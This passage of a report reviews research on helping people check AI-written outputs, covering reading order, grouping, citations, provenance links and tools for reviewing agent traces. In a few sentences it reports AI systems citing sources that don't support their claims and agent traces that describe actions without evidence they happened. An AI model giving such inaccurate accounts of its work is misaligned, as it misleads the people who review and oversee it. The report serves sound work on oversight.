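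Dependency order instead places parts next to the ones they rely on. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli object in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that alphabetical order leaves the reviewer to work out how the changes connect. Their approach shows linked pieces one after another, such as a function and the code that calls it. In the engineer's report, the pipe length and the price per metre would come immediately before the total. If she has just read "9 km", she is more likely to notice that the total assumes 12 km. The argument from working memory is strongest for this order, because she doesn't have to remember a figure for as long.

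The experimental support is weaker than the argument. In their later experiment on working memory, Baum and colleagues could not reliably conclude whether the order of the parts affected review efficiency, though they did confirm that reviewers were more effective on small changes. Fregnan and colleagues point out that dependency order determines which parts should be next to each other but not which should come first. A tool could keep related parts together and show the riskiest set first.

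Reviewers don't seem to share one preferred order. Among reviews with out-of-order comments, Bouraffa and colleagues found that 20.6% went strictly from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% started with the file most similar to the pull request's description and ended with the least similar. Many of these reviews had comments on only a few files, and a reviewer who comments on two files will often match a given order by chance. No single rule described the order people followed in large reviews.

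Reviewers who departed from the default order also commented on a larger share of the files than those who followed it (42.1% versus 39.0%). Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that tools should encourage people to leave the default order, but part of the difference may come from how the study classified reviews. It counted a review as out of order if the reviewer went back even once, and someone who comments on more files has more chances to go back.

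### Ranking evidence so that a reader can stop

Order also matters within a single check. Suppose the engineer wants to verify one claim and the system offers her 30 sentences from the source documents. She only needs to read enough of them to be sure that the claim is right or wrong. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch et al., 2026) proposes ordering the sentences so that she reaches that point as early as possible.

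In their example, the claim is that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City. One sentence attributes the album to the band Forevermore, and another places the band's formation in Indianapolis. Neither refutes the claim alone, but together they do. If these sentences come first and third in the list, the reader can stop after three, one more than the minimum of two. The researchers score a ranking as

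$$\frac{1}{r - r^{*} + 1}$$

where *r* is the number of sentences she has to read and *r\** is the smallest number that would have been enough. Here the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1), or 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1 however many sentences the claim needs.

Ranking sentences separately by relevance works poorly, because the top two may both name the band and leave out where it formed. The researchers therefore also had language models build the list one sentence at a time, choosing each based on those already picked. On a benchmark of 1,000 claims, this raised the average score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 0.69 to 0.75. Its ranking was weakest when the reader had to combine the most sentences, scoring 0.51 for claims that needed three or more and 0.94 for claims that one sentence could settle. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.88 on half of the benchmark, against 0.83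 for GPT-4o.

The researchers then tested the GPT-4o ranking with five computer-science students, who judged claims from a set of 100. With the ranked list, the students could reveal sentences one by one and stop when they were ready to decide. In the comparison condition, they had to decide from a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected.

| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
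| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Cases in which people read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

With the ranked list, students read about a third fewer sentences and reached more correct verdicts than with the fixed selection, an unusual case of a format improving both speed and accuracy. But the order may not explain the gain in accuracy. Fewer undecided cases account for 18 of the 20 points between the two success rates. Students with the fixed selection could not ask for more sentences, so they could not decide when the model had left out a necessary one, while those with the ranked list could keep reading. Showing the same full list in random order would have separated the effect of order from that of having all the evidence. Five students from one university are also too few to show how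 much reviewers differ.

A reader can safely stop early only if nothing further down would change the verdict. Alt and colleagues checked samples of their benchmark to confirm that the evidence was not contradictory, and they leave mixed evidence for future work. In the engineer's documents, one survey might put the pipe length at 12 km and a later one correct it to 9 km. If the ranking puts the older survey first, she will accept the claim and stop. A ranking meant to catch errors could put the best supporting sentence and the best opposing sentence at the top.

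Ranking also saves little work when a claim has no support anywhere, which is a common fault in AI-written reports. The reader never reaches a sentence that settles the claim, so she has to read to the end or trust that the system would have put any real evidence near the top. The benchmark excludes claims that the annotators of one source dataset had labelled as lacking enough information.

### Moving attention and adding it

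Reordering the parts of an output doesn't give a reviewer more time to check them. Suppose she finds 60% of errors in the first of two parts and 35% in the second, as in the conversion of Fregnan and colleagues' result. If the two parts are equally likely to contain an error, swapping them changes which errors she misses but not how many she misses on average. If one part has a 30% chance of containing an error and the other 10%, she catches 54% of errors on average when the riskier part comes first and 41% when it comes last. The gain depends entirely on knowing which part is riskier. Compared with a random order, a reversed ranking reduces the share of errors she catches by as much as a correct ranking increases it.

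Reordering can bring a net gain in other ways. Dependency order could make each check easier, so that people find more errors with the same attention. Showing errors late may also reduce detection less for some types than for others. If Fregnan and colleagues are right that reviewers recognise a missing break at a glance, a tool could leave such patterns to the end and keep the beginning for code that people have to compare with its documentation. Bouraffa and colleagues summarise an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers, in which those who reviewed the tests before the main code found more of the defects in the tests and the same proportion of those in the main code.

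When two people review the same output, showing them the parts in opposite orders would spread their attention more evenly. With the same detection rates, and if the reviewers miss errors independently of each other, two people who both start at the top would together catch 84% of errors in the first part and 58% in the second. If they started from opposite ends, they would catch 74% in each. The average rises only from 71% to 74%, but the second part would no longer be read only by people who are already tired.

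## Grouping and categories

The engineer's next report contains 60 claims, and she wants the one that gives the district's leakage rate. Headings that group the claims let her skip most of the others. The time this saves depends on how many groups there are and how well each heading describes its group.

### How groups shorten a lookup

In an unsorted list of *n* claims, the one she wants is equally likely to be in any position, so she needs (*n* + 1)/2 looks on average, or 30.5 for 60 claims. Now suppose the report divides the claims into *k* equal groups, each with a clear and correct label. She reads labels until she reaches the right one, which takes (*k* + 1)/2 looks, and then reads the claims under it, which takes (*n*/*k* + 1)/2:

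$$\text{average looks} = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{n/k+1}{2} = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(k + \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

More groups mean more labels to read but fewer claims under each. The total number of looks is smallest when *k* equals *n*/*k*, so the best number of groups is the square root of *n*, or about eight for 60 claims. With six groups of ten, a reader needs 3.5 looks at labels and 5.5 at claims, or 9 in all. The exact number of groups matters little, since 4 groups and 15 groups both take 10.5 looks.

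Vague labels reduce the benefit of grouping. If two of the six labels seem equally likely to cover leakage, a reader looking for leakage will start with the wrong group half the time and read ten irrelevant claims, which raises the average from 9 looks to 14.

A misfiled claim takes longer to find. She reads an average of 3.5 labels and all ten claims in the group where the leakage rate belongs, then searches the other 50 claims, for a total of about 39 looks, which is more than she would need with no groups. But if only 10% of claims are misfiled, the average is 12 looks, and about 72% would have to be misfiled before the plain list became faster. The greater danger is that she stops after reading the group where the leakage rate belongs and concludes that the report doesn't give it.

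### Categorised search results

In *Bringing Order to the Web* (2000), Chen and Dumais tested whether grouping web search results helps people find pages faster. A program sorted the top 100 results for each query into 13 broad categories, such as "Automobile" and "Computers & Internet". Eighteen adults did 30 search tasks each, half with the grouped results and half with an ordinary ranked list. One task was to find a page about renting a Jaguar car among the results for "jaguar".

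The median search took 56 seconds with categories and 85 seconds with the list, so categories cut the time by 34%. The paper's abstract says that people were "50% faster" with categories, but it was the list that took about 50% longer. People also gave up on fewer tasks with categories, and the number of wrong answers did not differ reliably. They rated their confidence that they could find the information if it was there at 6.3 out of 7 with categories and 4.4 with the list. However, every task had an answer in the results, so the experiment didn't test whether people could tell when the information was missing.

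The formula predicts a much larger gain, from 50.5 looks to about 11 for 100 results in 13 equal categories. But it counts only looks, and people also spent time opening and reading pages, which takes as long in either layout. The list was also better than a random one, because the search engine had placed the answers to 17 of the 30 tasks in the top 20 results.

The categories helped even though the program's labels were imperfect. Its labels matched those of human editors almost 70% of the time, and in most other cases the program had added an extra label or assigned none. Between 5% and 40% of the results for each query went into an uncategorised group, but that group contained few of the answers. Categories would help less in a report where the claims people most need to find are also the hardest to classify.

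In *Optimizing Search by Showing Results In Context* (2001), Dumais, Cutrell and Chen then tried to find out which part of the design produced the gain. They tested seven layouts on the same tasks in four experiments, each with 18 to 20 people. Some layouts showed a summary under each page title, while others showed it only when the user pointed at the title.

| Layout | Summaries | Mean search time |
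|---|---|---|
| Groups with names and page titles | In view | 70.3 s |
| Groups with names and page titles | On pointing | 73.6 s |
| Groups with page titles but no names | On pointing | 82.3 s |
| Group names only, until the user opens a group | In view once opened | 84.3 s |
| Plain list | In view | 95.8 s |
| List with a category name on each result | In view | 98.8 s |
| Plain list | On pointing | 104.5 s |

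The list with category names contained the same information as the fastest layout but took about 40% longer to search. Adding the names to a plain list made no significant difference, so the benefit came from grouping related results. Sorting the engineer's claims under headings such as "cost" and "pipe age" would probably help her much more than tagging each claim with those words.

Removing the names from the groups did not slow people significantly either, perhaps because a few titles are enough to show what a group is about. But people opened more summaries without the names (4.2 per search instead of 2.8) and disliked the layout. Everyone used this layout before their other one, so lack of practice may have made it look slower than it was.

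Grouping search results tended to save more time when the answer was further down the search engine's ranking. When the answer was in the top 20, searches took 48.8 seconds with groups and 61.4 seconds with lists. When it ranked lower, they took 74.1 seconds with groups and 119.3 seconds with lists. This difference in time saved was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits the formula, because groups save the most reading when the answer is far down the list.

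Ambiguous category labels can slow people down. One of the few searches that took longer with groups was for the website of *Seattle Weekly*, a local news and entertainment paper. People probably searched both "Entertainment & Media" and "Society & Politics".

### Alphabetical lists and deeper hierarchies

An alphabetical list speeds up lookup only for someone who knows the first word of the entry she wants. An engineer may look under L for "leakage" when the report calls it "water loss". Halgren (1991), in *Information displays*, asked people to find either a term or a definition in alphabetical, categorical and random arrangements. Alphabetical and categorical arrangements worked about equally well when people searched for terms and the categories were distinct, but categorical arrangements did better on harder tasks. Surprisingly, overlapping categories reduced accuracy with the alphabetical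 arrangement but not with the categorical one. Halgren considers it unusual for non-experts to search for known terms in distinct categories, so an alphabetical list would least suit a reviewer working outside her own field.

Chen and Dumais put the category with the most results first, and they point out that this order gives up the familiar positions of an alphabetical list. An AI system that chooses new headings for every report has the same drawback. If all the engineer's reports used the same headings in the same order, she could go straight to "Costs".

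Long reports often have groups within groups. When Larson and Czerwinski tested such structures on the web for *Web Page Design* (1998), people took significantly longer with three levels than with two, even though, by the same arithmetic, three levels should take fewer looks. Finding one of 512 pages should take 13.5 looks on average with three levels of eight choices, and 25 with 16 groups of 32 pages. A medium combination of depth and breadth also did better than the broadest structure.

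In earlier menu experiments, about eight choices per level had worked best. Miller and Remington (2004), in *Modeling Information Navigation*, attribute the conflict between these results and Larson and Czerwinski's web experiment to the quality of the labels. People chose a wrong option less than 1% of the time in one of the menu experiments, while Larson and Czerwinski's participants often had to go back. To test this explanation, Miller and Remington simulated a user who scans links one at a time. Each link has a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it seems to lead to the target. The simulated user follows any link that scores at least 0.5 and, if that fails, returns to try the others. The simulation matched the menu experiments when the labels were highly reliable and the web experiment when they were less reliable.

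Each extra level gives a reader another chance to pick the wrong label. If she picks the right one 90% of the time at each level, she gets through two levels without a mistake 81% of the time and three levels 73% of the time. Nested subheadings therefore need better labels than a single level of headings. The simulation shows that label quality could account for the conflicting results, but menus and web pages also differ in other ways.

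### Splitting a code change by purpose

All these experiments measured lookup, but an inspection requires the engineer to read all 60 claims. Grouping can help her only if it makes each claim easier to judge or leads her to compare claims she would otherwise read separately.

Programmers often recommend grouping code changes by purpose. A single pull request may add a feature and also reorganise existing code, and the reviewer then has to work out which lines belong to which job. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether separating the two helps. Twenty-eight professional developers and graduate students reviewed a change to a small Java version of Pac-Man. The change gave one of the enemies a new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies to another part of the code. It covered seven files and about 100 lines,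 and the researchers had planted three bugs in it.

Half the participants received all the code in one pull request, and the other half received it in two, one for each purpose. The researchers balanced the groups for experience and knowledge of the game. Every participant first practised by adding three features to the game. There was no time limit.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | *p* |
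|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 | |
| Planted bugs found, of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| Wrongly reported bugs | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 s | 802 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more of the three bugs, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 0.8 fewer bugs per reviewer to 0.4 more. Only one of the 28 participants found the third bug, so almost all the information about hit rates comes from the other two bugs.

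The clearest apparent benefit was fewer wrong reports. When reviewers received one pull request, 77% of their bug reports were correct, compared with 94% when they received two. But this evidence is weaker than the *p* value of 0.03 suggests. The published averages imply that six of the 14 reviewers with one pull request made one wrong report each, as did one of the 14 with two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p* value of about 0.08. di Biase and colleagues also tested several outcomes and chose not to correct for this, which makes a chance finding more likely.

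Screen recordings offer a plausible explanation. Reviewers with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. One reviewer with the combined change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method, a false alarm that looking at the other classes would have prevented. If this explanation is right, splitting helped reviewers judge the code better. They may also simply have become more cautious about reporting bugs, which would lower both hits and false alarms.

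Reviewers in both groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well and agreed to a similar degree that the code was correct. Those with two pull requests rated the structure higher. As with file order, people's opinion of a format is weak evidence of how many errors it helps them find.

di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier user study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks with separated changes and took about as long. The benefit could also be larger for long AI-written changes, where a reviewer has more unrelated code to sort out. A change of 100 lines mostly fits in a reviewer's head, so it is a weak test of that possibility.

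A reviewer can also group the questions instead of the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes phased inspection, a method from the early 1990s in which each pass through a program checks for one kind of property. The engineer could go through her report once for units and again for dates. She would have only one question to think about at a time, but she would make 120 checks for 60 claims.

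### Comparing many outputs at once

Differences between an AI system's answers to the same question may reveal errors. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) asked 24 graduate students to compare 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4. The questions were requests for everyday advice, such as how to skim a book, and participants had ten minutes to list as many differences between the models as they could.

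The ordinary layout listed the answers grouped by model. The experimental layouts helped people compare corresponding parts of different answers. One placed the answers side by side and gave matching sentences the same colour. To find the matches, a program measured how many words each pair of sentences shared, allowing for their length. Starting with the most similar pair, it grouped sentences that had similar wording and came at a similar point in their answers. At least 70% of the sentences in each group had to come from different answers, and a sentence with no match stayed on its own.

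Students found significantly more differences with the experimental layouts, but they also worked longer (9.7 minutes instead of 8.8), and people who spent more time tended to find more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the layouts kept participants engaged, so part of the gain may come from extra effort. They counted the differences people listed but did not score how many were real, so the study gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. In a second task, people chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The layouts did not significantly affect time or success, possibly because nine short emails are few enough to read in full.

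Participants noticed that some groups of sentences came from only one model, and one participant inferred that a sentence without a colour was probably unique. Matching sentences in this way could also help the engineer compare ten AI-written versions of her report. If nine mention the cost of closing roads and one doesn't, the matching would show the omission.

But another participant said that he stopped reading a sentence in full when its colour matched one he had already seen. He could therefore miss a difference between two matching sentences, such as one giving the pipe length as 12 km and the other as 9 km. One of the experimental layouts reduces this risk by listing matching sentences under each other and greying out words that repeat in the same position, so the two numbers would stand out. It doesn't help when all ten versions contain the same error, because it would grey out the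 wrong figure too.

Pulling sentences out of their answers also removes context. In a separate case study, a participant checking legal advice about confusingly similar trademarks needed the surrounding text to understand a sentence. *Evalet* (2025) goes further by extracting short fragments from many outputs and mapping them by function. A reviewer can then compare fragments that serve the same purpose even when their wording differs.

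### Errors that groups reveal and hide

Grouping related claims within a single output reveals some errors that are hard to see one claim at a time. Suppose a report lists installation dates for the pipes on eight streets. A date of 1926 looks plausible alone, but if the other seven pipes date from 1958 to 1964, an engineer may suspect that someone swapped the last two digits of 1962. The 1926 date could also be right, in which case the comparison raises a false alarm. And if all eight dates come from the same outdated register, they may be consistent but wrong.

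A table can also expose omissions. If a report is supposed to give the length, age, material and number of repairs for each of eight streets, a missing repair count leaves an empty cell in a table, while in prose a reader would see 31 of the 32 facts with nothing to mark the gap. But the table wouldn't show that a ninth street is missing. To notice that, the reader would need a separate list of streets.

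Contradictions are harder to spot when the two claims are in different groups. The report might give the pipe length as 9 km under "Network" but use 12 km under "Costs". If 60 claims are split into six groups of ten, 1,500 of the 1,770 possible pairs (85%) span two groups. The share of contradictions that span groups would be lower, because related claims are more likely than random ones to be in the same group. Ordering the claims by dependency would keep the two pipe lengths together.

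A second grouping could reveal some of the contradictions that the first one hides. After reading the claims by topic, the engineer could re-sort them by street and see the two lengths side by side. She could also re-sort them by source document and check all the claims from one document while she has it open. Both views would add reading time, so they are most useful for the claims that matter most to the decision.

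Labels can also mislead reviewers about where errors are likely to be. Suppose an AI agent changes 60 files and puts 40 of them under "Renamed variables, no change in behaviour". A reviewer will spend most of her time on the other 20. If one of the 40 changes the program's behaviour, opening five at random gives her a 12.5% chance of finding it. A script that repeats the renaming on the original code and compares the results could check all 40.

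## Indexes, citations and links to evidence

To judge the claim that her district has 12 km of mains, the engineer first has to find the page that gives the length, which could be in any of the report's sources, about 25 documents in all. Headings, search, citations and links can all help her find it faster. She still has to judge the claim herself, and these aids seldom help her decide which claims to check.

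### Headings and search

A traditional abstract of a research paper is a single paragraph, while a structured abstract has subheadings such as "Aim", "Method" and "Results". In a 1997 paper, the psychologist James Hartley described two experiments that compared how well people search the two kinds. In the first, psychology undergraduates saw eight abstracts on a screen, one at a time, and answered two yes-or-no questions about each. In the second, students searched a printed set of 29 abstracts for five that reported a particular kind of sample and method, such as university students and questionnaires. In both experiments, people searched the structured abstracts faster and made fewer mistakes.

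These were lookups, since the students knew what they were looking for. Their mistakes were about what an abstract contained, so the results don't show that headings help people notice when an abstract is wrong.

The headings may not account for the whole benefit either. Hartley's team wrote the structured versions and nearly always had to go back to the full articles, because the traditional abstracts left out details such as sample sizes. So the two versions may have differed in content as well as layout. The team had also simplified most of the abstracts. In a 2004 review, *Current findings from research on structured abstracts*, Hartley argues that this limits how far the findings apply, and that a proper comparison would use abstracts written by the articles' own authors. Studies with real, more complicated abstracts in the medical database MEDLINE have not found faster searching.

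The rewriting did uncover some problems in the original abstracts. When the team had to fill in a "Method" section, they noticed that the sample size was missing, and some articles contained results that seemed to conflict with what the abstract stated or omitted. But it was the writers who found these problems, by going back to the articles. A required heading for survey dates would expose a missing date in the engineer's report, as an empty table cell does, though the AI system might make up a date to fill the gap.

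A contents list shows all of a report's headings together, so a reader can jump to "Costs" without scrolling. Search takes her to every occurrence of a word. If she searches for "km", she will see "9 km" under "Network" and "12 km" under "Costs" one after the other, even if they are 20 pages apart. But she will miss "12,000 metres", and she won't think to search for lengths unless she already suspects a problem with them.

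Other devices lead out of the report to its sources, and they differ in how much of the journey they save.

| Device | Work it saves | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a document | Working out which document to open | Finding the passage and judging it |
| Link to a passage | Finding the passage | Judging whether it supports the claim |
| Link to a field in a table or database | Finding the number | Judging whether it is the right number for the sentence |
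| Web page restored to the state an AI agent saw | Repeating the agent's searches and filters | Judging whether they were the right ones |

### Citations that don't support the claim

AI systems often mention a source without linking to it, as in "according to industry guidance". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations with AI models. A program detected wording that credited a source in 31.9% of them but found a web address in only 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Allowing for the program's mistakes, the ratio is probably between 10 and 20 to 1. Crediting a source was almost uncorrelated with including a web address. The true gap may be smaller, because the released records may have lost links that users saw.

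A link may be dead, open a page on another subject, or open a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 AI models for all three faults. A program paired each citation with its claim and tried the link, and an AI judge, calibrated through human review, assessed whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. When the models searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their citations fell, while the measures of working links and relevant pages stayed stable. A reviewer therefore has to read the cited pages to find the most important fault, lack of support for the claim, because she learns little about it from seeing that a few links open on the right subject.

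Unsupported citations have been common in long answers. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) summarises an earlier test, SourceCheckup, in which human annotators found that 50–90% of citations lacked full support from the medical sources they cited. It also describes more recent work in which systems that retrieve documents before answering usually cited correctly, though longer answers tended to leave more claims without full attribution.

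A bad citation can let an error through, but it can also accompany a true claim. The engineer's report might give the correct length of 9 km but link to a page about the neighbouring district. She would then have to search for the right page herself or reject a correct claim.

Linking to a shorter passage should let readers judge the evidence faster, but AI models may be worse at choosing shorter passages. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) had models cite single sentences, paragraphs or longer blocks. Citation quality was lowest for single sentences and highest for paragraphs. One reason is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. "They were all laid in 1962" supports a claim about the district's mains only if the sentence before it shows what "they" are. The experiment didn't measure people's checking, but it suggests a compromise in which the link opens the whole paragraph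 and highlights the key sentence.

### Links from a phrase to its source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested provenance links, which connect a passage of an output to the source material that supports it. Their system shows an AI-written summary of a patient's medical notes next to the notes. When the reader points at a phrase in the summary, the system highlights the matching passage in the notes.

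The researchers made the links by having GPT-4 write the summary, split it into small claims and match each claim to a passage. The links therefore show where the model found support afterwards, which may not be the passages it used when writing the summary.

The researchers recruited 21 people, mostly from a university-affiliated advisory council of patients and families, and analysed the answers of 20. Their median age was 60. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about notes whose summaries medical experts had verified. They had links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right. An answer counted as correct only if the person chose all the right options and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

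| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary contained an error** | | |
| Correct answers | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Average time | 2.9 min | 1.8 min |
| **Experts had verified the summary** | | |
| Correct answers | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| **All questions together** | | |
| Average time | 2.5 min | 1.4 min |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The improvement for summaries with errors is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the improvement for verified summaries could be (*p* = 0.08). Confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the summary was wrong, people without links gave a wrong answer seven times out of eight and people with links were mostly right, but both groups felt about equally sure of their answers.

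One of the erroneous summaries stated that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The link led to a line in the notes that recorded the patient's hypertension as stable. A patient who didn't know the word "hypertension" might never have found that line without the link.

However, the questions in the experiment directed readers to the part that was wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote them so that people could answer correctly only by noticing a conflict between the summary and the notes. The engineer has no such hint about which of her 40 claims to doubt. The experiment shows that links help people judge a doubtful claim once they are looking at it, but it doesn't measure how often people find errors when they search a whole summary.

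For ten sets of notes, medical experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, while 18 led to passages with a slightly different meaning and 12 were wrong. The wrong links largely came from errors in the summaries, so the overall accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds. If a summary mentions a test that never took place, the notes contain no correct passage to link to, and the model may choose the closest one. A reader will catch the error if that passage contradicts the claim, but a passage that merely looks similar may reassure her, a risk that Kambhamettu and colleagues also point out.

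Having experts correct everything in advance is slow. Experts took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary against 300 words of notes, although reading both would take about two minutes at 240 words a minute. It is worth the time only when many people will rely on the same summary or when an error could do serious harm.

### Links built into the writing

An AI model can also create links as it writes. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method for generating text from structured data such as tables. Instead of a number, the model writes a reference to a field in the data, and an ordinary program inserts the value. In the engineer's report, the model would write "The district has", a reference to the field for pipe length, and "km of mains". The model can't miscopy the number, because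 it never writes it. It can also write a calculation, such as pipe length times price per metre, so that the reader can trace a total to its inputs.

Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball match summaries and found that over 99% pointed to the right data field. They also tried adding links afterwards with a program that searched the text for each value in the data, but only 35–46% of those links were right. A matching number is poor evidence of where a figure came from, because 12 might be one player's points and another's rebounds.

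To test whether the links helped people, the researchers asked 60 online workers to decide whether basketball summaries agreed with a table of match statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers created errors by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. People identified errors equally often with and without links, but with links they took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and rated the task 14% easier.

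The way the researchers planted the errors may help explain why the links didn't raise accuracy. When someone pointed at a wrong number, the link led to a field containing that same number, so they could catch the error only by noticing that the field was for the wrong player or statistic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn of a related problem in which the reference is right but the words around it are wrong. For example, "Leakage fell to 18%" could link correctly to the figure of 18% even if leakage had risen.

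The gap between the two experiments probably also reflects how hard it was to find the evidence without links. A basketball fan can find a player's row in a table, and one participant said that doing so without links "just took longer". But many patients can't easily match plain English to a doctor's abbreviations. Links should raise accuracy most where reviewers would otherwise fail to find the evidence, and mainly save time where they would find it anyway.

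Saving time helps the engineer find more errors only if she uses it to check more claims. With her original report, she had time to check ten of the 40 claims and caught 16% of the errors, because she sometimes failed to find the right page or to see the problem on it. Suppose she took three minutes to check each claim, including two to find the page. If links always take her to the right page in half a minute, she can check 20 claims and catch 40% of the errors. If she still checks only ten and finishes early, she will catch 20%.

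Both systems used models from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may make different mistakes. Later designs have tried to reveal evidence in stages. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) splits each cited sentence into single testable claims and lets the reader expand its citations step by step. Other researchers have begun linking an AI agent's answer to the actions that produced it, rather than linking text to documents.

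### Finding steps in an agent's trace

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a long trace, a record of its steps. A reviewer may need to know when it ran a test, which files it produced or where it spent most of its time. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that separates the trace into views for these purposes, including a timeline, a feed of the agent's reasoning and tool use, and a list of files.

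Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent's standard dashboard. The traces came from research tasks, such as training a program to classify medical images. Participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard, which accounts for some of the accuracy difference in such a small group.

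The quiz tested people's ability to look up specific information, and it included directions to the relevant part of each interface to reduce the effect of unfamiliarity. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files and about how long the agent had spent on different activities, for which it has dedicated views. Reviewers who don't know that anything went wrong don't have specific questions like these to start from.

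In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's trace as a branching diagram. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with the diagram and five with the agent's ordinary text log. Some of the questions asked where an error had occurred or what had caused it. People answered 95% correctly with the diagram, in an average of 44.0 seconds, and 76% correctly with the log, in an average of 99.7 seconds.

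Readers who are asked where an error occurred already know that there is one. The diagram also marks failed steps in red. In one case Yan and colleagues describe, a user spotted three red steps in a branch of the diagram, including a search tool that had reached its usage limit and a call to a tool that the agent couldn't use. He traced the agent's failure to write a web page to its lack of permission to save files. The computer had already recorded all three red steps as failures. The diagram won't mark a step in red if the agent successfully opens an outdated pipe survey and uses its figures.

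In earlier interviews for the same project, 12 experienced users of coding agents also questioned whether they could trust traces. Existing traces often described what an agent claimed to have done without evidence that it had. This is a reason for traces, and even more for summaries of them, to link to the actual command, file or web page.

### Restoring the pages an agent used

A link may not be enough for a user to check what an agent found on the web. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent opens a property site, enters a location, selects a student filter and sorts by price. If the user follows an ordinary link to the site, she may land on its default page and have to repeat those steps.

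*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) first measured how much of an agent's trace a reviewer needs. Two researchers labelled every step in 96 traces from two collections of web tasks. They counted a step as evidence if a reviewer would need it to trace or verify the answer, so search terms and filters could count as well as facts. They excluded failed attempts, scrolling, blocked pages and repeated searches that found nothing new. On average, an agent took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps (25%) and 2.2 pages (42%) counted as evidence.

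The figure of 25% depends on that definition. A failed search doesn't support the agent's answer, but it could explain why the agent missed a better one. The agents also used models from 2025, and longer tasks may produce a different mix of steps.

HANSEL is a program that finds these pages and reopens them as the agent saw them. It first converts the trace into a standard list of steps, each recording what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page address. It then groups consecutive steps on the same page and gives the list to GPT-5.4, together with the user's question and the agent's answer. GPT-5.4 selects the pages the answer relied on and the passages or settings that matter on each. HANSEL opens each selected page in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, and highlights the selected items in red.

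The pages are live, so the user can correct a mistake without starting again. In one of the Detroit traces, the agent searched in Highland Park, a separate city, but correctly set the student filter and sorted by price. The user only had to change the location.

Fourteen people from a university did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and source links. Both interfaces also gave access to the full trace. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks. Participants had five minutes for each task and had to submit the right answer, so rejecting a wrong one wasn't enough.

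| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the final answer was correct | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The evidence that HANSEL saves time is good for such a small study. The times in the table exclude trials with a wrong final answer. Excluding them could have distorted the comparison, but the saving was nearly the same in an analysis of all 112 trials, at about 45 seconds after adjusting for differences between tasks and people.

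The difference in accuracy was not significant. If the trials are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points worse with HANSEL to 22 points better. When the agent was wrong, the difference was only two trials. Some people may have realised the agent was wrong but not found the right answer in time, so these figures could understate how often people noticed errors.

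Confidence rose by 1.23 points, a highly significant increase. Some of it may be justified, but people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in nine of the 28 trials in which the agent was wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether people felt surer mainly when they were right.

Recordings of the sessions suggest that checking took longer with the ordinary interface because people often moved back and forth between the agent's answer and a separate browser. One participant repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. Among trials that ended in a correct answer, people stayed inside the interface in half of those with HANSEL and in only two of the 42 without it. HANSEL might save more time in normal use, since participants controlled the researchers' computer over a video call, and several opened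 pages in a separate browser because the embedded ones were too small. But the researchers watched every session and asked for correct answers, and people working alone might check an agent's work less carefully.

### Missing evidence

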